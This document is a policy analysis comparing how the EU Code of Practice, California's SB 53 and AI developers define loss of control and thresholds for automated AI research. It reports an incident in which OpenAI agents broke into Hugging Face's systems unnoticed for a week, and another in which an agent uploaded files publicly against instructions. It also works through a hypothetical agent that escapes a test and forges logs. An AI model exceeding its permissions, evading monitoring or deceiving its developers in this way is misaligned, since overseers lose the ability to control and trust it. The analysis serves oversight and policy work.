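OpenAI had not declared any autonomy threshold reached before the Hugging Face breach, and by then its Preparedness Framework no longer contained one. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. It later designated another model, Astra, as Critical, also for cybersecurity, but Astra had no part in the breach. Anthropic's November determination concerned automated research.

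An autonomy threshold might not have changed much. Breaking into another company's systems would not alone have met the old replication standard, which involved a model copying its own weights there and paying for the computers to run them. xAI's dishonesty score would not have helped either. Anthropic's current threshold fits only partly. OpenAI's agents did compromise some of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which is the kind of sensitive asset Anthropic has in mind, but agents in a test are not systems that people rely on heavily.

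Agents that go unnoticed for a week have arguably undermined human control, which makes Google DeepMind's wording seem closer, but the delay may reflect poor monitoring more than stealth. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had tools.

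The best match is OpenAI's own description of long-range autonomy, together with a warning the company had placed under cybersecurity fifteen months earlier. OpenAI warned there that a model with both long-range autonomy and cybersecurity abilities might bypass isolation and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High. The company had therefore identified the danger correctly, but it lacked adequate protection in the test where the agents were running.

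Testing before release had already missed other problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught, so the company paused access. In September, OpenAI began publishing such cases under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, starting with six. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from April 2026, in which a group of agents was told to use only local files, but one agent uploaded some to the public internet so that the others could reach them. The upload did little harm and required no unusual ability, so a threshold set at catastrophic harm would not catch it.

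These incidents can show only a limited amount about catastrophe because of the test conditions, but they count against ruling out a risk on the grounds that a model can't get past its containment.

OpenAI responded by setting a new threshold based on a specific model. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and of all tool use by Astra. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A reference model is a crude measure and of little use to outsiders, but staff can apply it without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means.

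In November, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor a model, though they did not attach a number to it.

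## How do the EU Code of Practice and California law define loss of control?

The EU and California both expect the largest AI developers to prepare for loss of control, but they define it differently. The EU Code of Practice defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. California's law focuses mostly on how much harm a model does, or could do, when it evades control. Neither sets a capability threshold, so developers have to set their own.

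### The European definition

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models available. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a provider can meet those duties. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the Act. The people who chaired the drafting said in a statement in the *AI Act Documents* that they had assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

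The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It names eight possible sources of the risk:

- misalignment with human intentions or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it
- deception
- self-replication
- self-improvement
- resistance to changes in its goals
- power-seeking
- building or improving AI systems autonomously

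The glossary defines only deception, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Its example is a model that detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

The list combines abilities, such as self-replication, with tendencies, such as power-seeking. It is only illustrative, because the risk "may" come from these sources. A model could have several of these traits and stay under control, and people could lose control of a model with none of them if nobody was monitoring it. The list includes self-improvement and autonomous AI-building, which places automated AI research under loss of control, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic give it a separate threshold.

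The Code does not specify how often, or for how long, attempts to stop a model would have to fail before people could no longer "reliably" stop it. It also does not specify which people would have to lose that ability. For example, if thieves stole a model and ran it on their own computers, they could shut it down but its developer could not.

The definition also concerns "a model", so it fits the gradual scenarios poorly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which people might still be able to switch off any particular AI system but lose their influence over the economy and the state. The Code has a broader category for this, risks to society as a whole, whose examples include concentration of power and economic security. Providers have to consider these risks, but they decide for themselves which ones their model poses.

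### What a provider has to define for itself

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its summary of the Code that loss of control is one of four risks providers must always assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

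The provider must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using what the Code calls systemic risk tiers. It must define these tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, although it may add tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

The EU Code of Practice lets a provider use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of the four, so a provider can't respond to the difficulty of measuring it by leaving out tiers, the way OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does for replication and long-range autonomy.

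The provider has to supply almost everything else:

- the content of each tier, and the safeguards that go with it
- an argument that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable
- a safety margin, to allow for weak testing, later gains in ability, and safeguards that fail
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far

The Code does not define an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could set quite different thresholds for the same tier and both comply, if each could justify its choice to the AI Office, the EU body that receives their documentation. But a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it.

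The Code's tiers have to be about capabilities, but an appendix also lists sources of risk outside the model, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and its interactions with other AI systems. A company could therefore give an existing model more access and less supervision without changing tier.

The Code partly makes up for this through the Model Report, which providers must send to the AI Office for each model. The provider must describe in the report how it uses the model, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models. It must also update the report if a change in use seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable.

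### California's definition

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

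The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to a harm that meets three conditions:

1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
2. It arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

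A model that evades control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if the evasion could lead to harm on that scale. (The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, judged as if a person had committed them.)

The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. Ten escapes that each destroyed $200 million of property would cost $2 billion altogether, but none would meet the condition. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the total.

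California's wording also requires the model itself to evade control. If a developer stopped monitoring a model and could no longer direct it, the European definition might apply but California's probably would not. But California's wording is broader in one respect, because it mentions users. An agent that ignored its user's order to stop would be evading control even if the developer could still switch it off.

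The law has a separate list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring

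The legislature did not define "loss of control" here or explain how it differs from evading control. It set a much lower threshold for harm, since one injured person is enough to make a loss of control reportable.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody is harmed, and it has two further conditions. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, presumably so that testers don't have to report behaviour they provoked on purpose. It must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which refers back to the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The developer has to judge this first, because it files the report.

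Like the Code, SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses them, and the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The company also sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. California requires the company to follow its own framework, but has no equivalent of the EU rule that a company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

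### An agent leaves its test environment

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased agent a security exercise on an isolated computer. The agent finds a flaw, reaches the internet and runs there for two days before staff notice and shut it down. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $300,000.

Under the European definition, it is debatable whether staff lost control. They could not direct the agent while they didn't know where it was, but they stopped it on their first attempt. The company would still have to consider the escape when it assessed loss of control. Whether the company had to file an incident report would depend on what the agent did after it escaped.

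In California, most of the reporting clauses do not apply because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the clause on deception. Forging the activity logs so that staff saw nothing would be deceptive, though exploiting a software flaw is not obviously so. The exemption for evaluations would probably not apply, since the exercise tested security skills. The company would then have to decide whether the forgery showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

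| What the agent does | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets out through a flaw and touches nobody else's systems | Probably a "near miss", which can oblige the company to review its framework | No report |
| Copies its own weights to an outside server | Report within five days | No report unless someone is hurt |
| Breaks into another company's computers | Report within five days if the breach is serious | No report unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic |
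| Forges logs to hide what it did | No separate deadline, but deception is a named source of loss of control | Report within 15 days if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 most resembles the third case. The five-day period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets a later deadline.

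California's approach has advantages, since injuries and dollars are easier to count than degrees of control, and a minimum level of harm spares officials many reports about minor software faults. But for loss of control, most of its reporting clauses apply only after harm has occurred. A regulator would want to hear about a harmless escape before a harmful one happens, yet SB 53 would guarantee a report only if the agent had also lied to its developer and the company considered the lie serious enough. The European text is vaguer about what counts as loss of control, but it covers more of these early cases.

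### How companies have answered

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines the two definitions. It starts with the European one and adds, as forms of loss of control, two of the ways a model can cause catastrophe under California law: evading control and committing serious crimes autonomously.

The merger is inexact. California counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its 50 people. OpenAI mentions only fatalities, though it gives the figure as an example of severe harm, not a minimum. OpenAI also lists fewer causes than the Code. It includes misalignment, deception and self-improvement, but not self-replication, power-seeking or resistance to changes in goals. However, the examples for its highest tier include something close to power-seeking, in which a model can acquire resources despite active countermeasures.

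It is doubtful whether OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control are measurable in the way the Code requires. A model reaches the highest tier when monitoring can no longer reliably detect that it is evading control. OpenAI could plant evasions and count how many its monitors miss, but it could not count the evasions they miss in ordinary use. The tiers are also mostly "exploratory", which is hard to reconcile with a duty to use them when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

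The same document also has a different legal status in each place. In California it is OpenAI's official framework, which the company must follow. In the EU it is a public summary of a fuller framework, and the AI Office is entitled to see the unredacted version. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU.

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments apart. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". It now also covers harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's page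 on voluntary commitments. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate statement of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be.

In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of "catastrophic" and reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. If an escaped agent killed 60 people, the incident would meet California's definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

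This separation affects which promises the state can enforce. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its official framework, but that rule probably doesn't cover promises made only in a voluntary policy. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

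The shared vocabulary may make these documents look more consistent than they are. In a summary in *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, finds the term "loss of control" in SB 53, the EU Code, a US Senate bill and several companies' policies. It argues that policymakers still lack a shared, actionable understanding of the term.

### Penalties and public information

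Only California's Attorney General can sue under the part of SB 53 that covers frameworks and incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. If a firm ignored its own loss-of-control thresholds, the publicity would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

But the public may see little of what companies report. California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027, so no official count was due by early December 2026. Under the EU Code, companies report to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

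California officials must also review some of the law's definitions every year, again starting by January 2027. The review covers which models and developers count as "frontier", but not what counts as catastrophic risk or loss of control.

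## When can an AI system be said to replace AI researchers?

Neither the EU Code nor California's law specifies how much of a company's research an AI system must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. Several developers have set their own thresholds with a job-level anchor, meaning they specify a human role or team that an AI system could replace. This kind of threshold is easy to understand, but a job's boundaries are vague, and AI changes the job long before it can do all of it.

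### The wordings

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, because it feared that advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. The lower one, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was the ability to do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a single threshold, which is met if the company's models could replace its research staff or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

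OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) also combines the two ideas, since a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement through its ability as a researcher or the speed of progress it causes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The table covers only the wordings based on jobs.

| Threshold | What the AI system must do | Comparison | Cost limit |
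|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | One junior employee | None |
| Anthropic, present threshold (2026) | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | The whole research staff | "competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)" |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Have an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers' 2024 baseline | None |
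| OpenAI, leading indicator for Critical (2025) | Be "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Unstated | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 (2025) | Fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI | Any such team | Roughly comparable, counting all costs |

These anchors cover very different amounts of work. Anthropic's old threshold concerned one junior employee, while its current one concerns everyone who does research there, including those who choose what to investigate. A model that could do the work of every junior researcher but no senior one would not meet the current job-based wording. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

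Anthropic dropped the entry-level anchor when it rewrote its policy. The rewriting began in February 2026, the same month the company admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had a reason besides convenience, since the main worry behind the old threshold was sabotage from within, which now has a separate threshold. Still, the company replaced a threshold its models were approaching with one that was much further away.

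OpenAI's High level differs from the others because it doesn't require the model to replace anyone. A model reaches it if its effect is as large as that of giving every researcher an assistant. A model could do this without resembling an engineer, for example by saving each researcher a few minutes on hundreds of small tasks.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls this level "not too high", meaning that models below it are not frightening in terms of self-improvement. It objects that reaching the level triggers only security controls. AI Lab Watch also wants safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model internally.

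### What counts as the job

The meaning of "fully automate" depends on which tasks make up the work. An entry-level researcher writes code and runs experiments, but also asks colleagues for advice, learns the company's methods and notices when a result looks wrong. "Remote-only" excludes tasks that must be done in the office, but leaves unclear whether these less visible tasks count.

Part of a junior employee's value is what they will be able to do in three years. A model that matches their current output may never grow into a senior role, so whether it has fully automated the job depends on whether that growth counts as part of the job.

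Every junior researcher has a manager, so an AI replacement should presumably have one too. But if the manager spends two hours a week with a new hire and fifteen with the AI system, the manager is doing part of the researcher's job. A fair comparison would hold the manager's time constant, but none of the wordings requires this. The problem is worse when the AI is supposed to replace a whole research staff, since that staff includes most of the people qualified to supervise it. If executives still chose the research goals, readers might disagree about whether this was full substitution.

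It is also unclear which human workers the AI is being compared with. OpenAI doesn't say how much better its "highly performant" engineer is than a typical one. "Superhuman" could mean better than the average scientist or better than the best one, at all of research or just parts of it. Google DeepMind's reference to any team presumably means that the AI must be able to replace every team, including the one with the hardest work. On a looser reading, replacing a single team would be enough, perhaps the one with the most routine work.

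Anthropic compares its models with its own staff, so the standard rises when it hires more capable people. Another company could adopt the same wording and end up with a different threshold.

### What the cost clause does

Under Anthropic's current wording, an AI system counts as a substitute for researchers only if it costs no more than about five times as much as they do. If a researcher costs a company $600,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, the limit is about $3 million. A system that did the same work for $2 million would meet the limit, but one that cost $12 million would not, however good its work was.

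A cost limit excludes systems that are too expensive to speed up a company's research much. If replacing a researcher cost $12 million, the company would usually do better to hire more researchers. Without a cost limit, as in Anthropic's 2025 wording, a system would count however expensive it was. The factor of 5 also makes the threshold apply before replacement saves any money, which is sensible for a warning because a company might pay extra for workers it can copy at once and run all night. Google DeepMind's stricter condition requires roughly comparable costs, which the $2 million system probably doesn't meet because it costs more than three times as much as the researcher.

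With a cost clause, a system can also cross the threshold without becoming more capable. If the price of running the $12 million system halved every year, it would reach the $3 million limit in two years. The system would also qualify at its current price if competition for talent pushed the researcher's cost up to $3 million, because the limit would then be $15 million.

Several accounting choices remain open:

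- **Time or output.** A system that costs ten times as much per hour but finishes in a quarter of the time costs two and a half times as much per project. It passes on one measure and fails on the other.
- **The price of computing.** A company could count what it pays to run its chips, or what customers would have paid to use them. The second figure may be much higher when chips are scarce.
- **Experiments.** Human researchers use a great deal of computing power too. Charging the AI system for its experiments but not charging the humans for theirs would make the AI look too expensive.
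- **Individual or total cost.** The words "entire set" suggest comparing the whole payroll with the whole cost of the AI. An expensive substitute for a few senior scientists could then be offset by cheap substitutes for everyone else.

With 1,000 researchers at $600,000 each, the payroll would be $600 million and the limit would be $3 billion. A developer near the threshold could plausibly get different answers by choosing different conventions, so it would need to set the conventions beforehand.

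### Why the anchor moves

Automation usually reaches some parts of a job before others. A researcher in 2024 might work 40 hours a week, with 20 spent writing and fixing code, 10 running experiments, 6 interpreting results and 4 deciding what to try next. If an AI system then takes over coding and running experiments, it takes over tasks that made up three quarters of the researcher's week.

When AI frees 30 hours of a researcher's week, she can take on more projects, and each of them needs someone to interpret the results, choose the next step and check the AI's work. A year later, those tasks fill her week. If a tester now asks whether AI can do her job, the answer is no, even though it does most of what the job consisted of in 2024. The tester could ask again after every advance and keep getting the same answer until there was nothing useful left for a person to do.

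The role of junior researcher is especially unstable, because junior staff tend to get the simpler tasks. A company might stop hiring for the role, or keep the title but expect new employees to manage a team of AI agents. Anthropic's phrase "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" would then describe either no one or a different kind of employee than it did in 2025.

OpenAI's baseline prevents part of this drift by fixing the comparison to how the researchers worked in 2024. But nobody can observe what the same researchers would produce today with their 2024 tools, so the company has to estimate it, for instance from staff surveys or trials in which they work without the AI.

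Anthropic's present threshold covers the whole research staff, so work still counts in the comparison when it moves from junior people to senior ones. But the staff now do their research with AI. If full substitution means that the company could do without all of them and lose nothing, then the AI alone has to match people and AI working together, and that standard rises as the tools improve.

Which version is better depends on where the danger comes from. A fixed description of the researcher's job will give an earlier warning, but the warning may be about tasks that no longer limit the speed of research. Updating the description as the job changes keeps attention on the work people still do, but the threshold may then be reached only when research is almost fully automated.

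### How much of the job AI can do

A model can pass many separate coding tests and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job. Suppose agents receive the question behind an unpublished paper and do all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the paper reject the result. Coding tests alone would not have revealed the problem. How much it matters depends on which researchers the threshold uses for comparison. A first-year researcher working alone on the same question might also have had the result rejected, so the failure would be weak evidence about whether the model meets an entry-level threshold. It would be better evidence about Anthropic's present threshold, which includes the people who can tell whether a result is good.

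Daily work is a better place to find such failures, and Anthropic has relied on it heavily. Its staff use a new model in their own work and explore how much of it the model can automate. A Hacker News thread started by andsoitis quotes the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the model did not seem close to substituting for its research staff, "especially relatively senior ones", but held the overall finding with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that the basis for its judgement was inherently difficult to explain clearly to others, because the model did so well on tests. To make the judgement more concrete, its report on the model includes excerpts that show where the model fell short of human researchers.

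In July, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers either. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below their level. It reached a similar view of Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Zinner, though it said its assessment of whether that model met the threshold as a whole was uncertain.

These findings come from a company judging its own products, but an outside investigation broadly supports them. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its results in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results as showing that human researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR also found that Anthropic was working with unreleased internal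 models. The released models that outsiders use to judge the company's progress may therefore be less advanced than the ones its researchers use.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and claims "strong progress", as The Indian Express also reports. The company describes the goal as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", without specifying how much of a researcher's job the model would have to do.

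### The case for a job as the yardstick

A reader with no technical training can understand what it would mean for a machine to do a researcher's job. A threshold based on replacing researchers is also closely tied to the danger. AI companies can hire only so many skilled people, but they can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. Once a model can affordably replace one researcher, it may be able to replace thousands.

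A job also requires abilities that nobody thought to list, while benchmarks measure only what their designers could specify and grade. Developers can train models to do well on benchmarks, but it is harder to train a model to pass as a good colleague for six months if it isn't one.

An AI company could test whether an AI system can replace its researchers, at least in a junior role. It could take the next 40 projects it would normally give to new hires, assign half of them at random to the AI system, and allow every project the same amount of a manager's time. Senior researchers would then grade the results without knowing who produced them. If the AI's work was as good and its cost was within the limit, it would have met the threshold for that role. The experiment would be slow and somewhat expensive, but the company could afford it.

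Showing that a model cannot replace AI researchers can take less work while models still fail at something basic. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model had not reached the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Once models pass that checkpoint, the company has to assess whether they can do a researcher's job.

### The case against

Nobody can run the same trial for an entire research staff, because a company would have to hand all its research to the AI system and wait to see whether progress slowed. That is roughly the situation the threshold is meant to provide warning of. The evidence for Anthropic's present anchor will therefore be a judgement about what would happen if the system replaced the staff.

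So far the companies have made most of these judgements themselves. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without any external evaluators. Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

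METR had much better access for its autumn investigation, but readers still could not check most of the reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Job-level evidence is especially likely to be redacted, because a detailed account of how AI does a laboratory's research also reveals how the laboratory works.

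The word "fully" is also a problem, because a company could truthfully report that a model had not fully replaced its researchers even if the model did 95% of the research. Whether that matters depends on how much the remaining 5% slows down the rest. If people can do their part quickly, research could speed up enormously even if every researcher kept their job.

In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the pace of progress, only a day after judging that Mythos 5.2 was not close to being able to replace its staff. The threshold would not have been met if it had consisted only of the job-level anchor.

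## When has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic based its November determination on the speed of AI progress. Its policy covers this with an acceleration multiplier, a threshold that states how many times faster AI progress must be than in a baseline period. Anthropic's multiple is two and OpenAI's is five. Two companies could report the same multiple and mean quite different things by it, even though a number looks more exact than a job description.

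### The wordings

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". The company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Automation must contribute enough that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

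The new rate must be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. The other is the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions, over at least three generations of models.

The first baseline guards against false alarms caused by higher spending. A company that bought far more chips might double its past pace of progress, but it would have progressed almost as fast without help from AI.

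The second baseline matters when progress is slowing for other reasons. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the usual pace in half, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before. Version 3.1 of the policy, in effect from April 2026, had only the first baseline, so this case could have counted. Anthropic ruled it out in July, reasoning that if other factors kept cancelling out the boost from AI, there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate.

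That keeps the threshold close to what Anthropic wants it to capture, which is the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But in such a case AI would already be contributing heavily to the research, and progress could jump once the shortage ended.

Neither baseline includes periods when AI contributed significantly, so a year of AI-driven progress cannot raise the threshold for the next year. However, someone has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. Rapid progress in 2025 would count toward the baseline if the contribution became significant in 2026, but not if it did so in 2024. Anthropic had avoided this question in February by naming a fixed period, 2018 to 2024.

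OpenAI's multiplier is the lagging indicator for its Critical level of self-improvement. A model meets this indicator if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

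Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies once people have used AI to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It has no numerical threshold.

| Threshold | Multiple | Compared with | What AI must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling |
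| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 | That rate, and the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions | The same |
| OpenAI, lagging indicator for Critical (2025) | 5, for several months | The time equivalent progress took in 2024 | Caused the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level (2025) | None | Historical rates | Contributed to the acceleration |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds differ by more than the gap between twofold and fivefold acceleration, because OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last several months. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring almost three years of progress. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* gives a similar figure and argues that the threshold comes too late. It also points out that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare releases, or specified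 how long "several months" is. Anthropic can act sooner because it can judge its threshold met based on progress it expects but hasn't yet seen.

### Why doubling means 81x

Anthropic explains its multiple using effective scaleup, which is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If training compute triples in a normal year, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of compute, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9x.

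Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal 9x progress into one, so the effective scaleup for that year has to be 9 × 9 = 81x. An 18x scaleup, which is double 9x, is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

Now suppose AI speeds up research but doesn't increase chip production. Compute still grows 3x, so algorithms have to supply the remaining 27x, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Measured on a log scale, algorithms must improve at three times their usual pace for overall progress to double.

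The same reasoning works for any multiple. If *m* is the multiple, and *c* and *a* are the usual yearly growth of compute and algorithms on a log scale, then algorithms have to run at this many times their usual pace:

*m* + (*m* − 1) × *c*/*a*

In Anthropic's example *c* and *a* are equal, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. If compute had been growing 9x a year and algorithms 3x, the answer would be 4. The more a company has depended on extra chips, the harder it is for better algorithms alone to double its pace. With a multiple of five and equal growth rates, algorithms would have to run at nine times their usual pace, improving almost 20,000-fold in a year. (OpenAI doesn't define its threshold by effective scaleup, so this is only a rough translation.)

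Anthropic chose round numbers for its example, but 3x is fairly close to one historical estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The paper adds that a fuller estimate would account for what models can do with their training and how algorithmic gains depend on model scale.

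### Why doubling researchers' productivity is not enough

In its February wording, Anthropic asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this was unclear, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In the April revision, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

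Doubling the pace of AI progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' output. Suppose AI tools double what every researcher gets done, and algorithms then improve twice as fast on a log scale. Algorithms would improve 9x in a year instead of 3x. With compute still growing 3x, the effective scaleup would be 27x instead of 9x, or one and a half years of normal progress.

Even this is optimistic, because doubling research effort usually makes discovery less than twice as fast. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and compete for the same equipment. A standard way to model this is to raise effort to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, doubling effort makes discovery about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. The threefold rise in algorithmic progress in Anthropic's example would then take nine times as much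 research effort.

The parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up cause a further loss. If AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28 days, 8 for the AI's share and 20 for the rest, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up couldn't exceed five times unless AI also took over some of the remaining work.

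By the same formula, a company whose AI works ten times faster than people would need to apply it to about 74% of its research to triple the overall speed, and to almost 99% to go nine times faster. The last few percent of a researcher's job can therefore matter a lot. If people still did 5% of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than 20 times faster.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which it probably would not. If writing code took almost no time, researchers would write more of it wherever that helped them avoid wasting time or compute, for example on a failed training run. The true speed-up could then be higher than the formula predicts.

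### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Waiting for experiments accounts for much of the research time that AI cannot simply shorten. Researchers have to try each new training method on a model, and a hundred researchers testing different methods may all need the same chips. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that wants to use more of these systems may have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

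How much additional AI researchers speed up progress depends partly on whether research labour and computing power are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, each is of little use without the other, and adding a million AI researchers to a fixed supply of chips mostly means longer waits to run experiments. If they are substitutes, more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of experimental compute as one of several ways a speed-up could stall.

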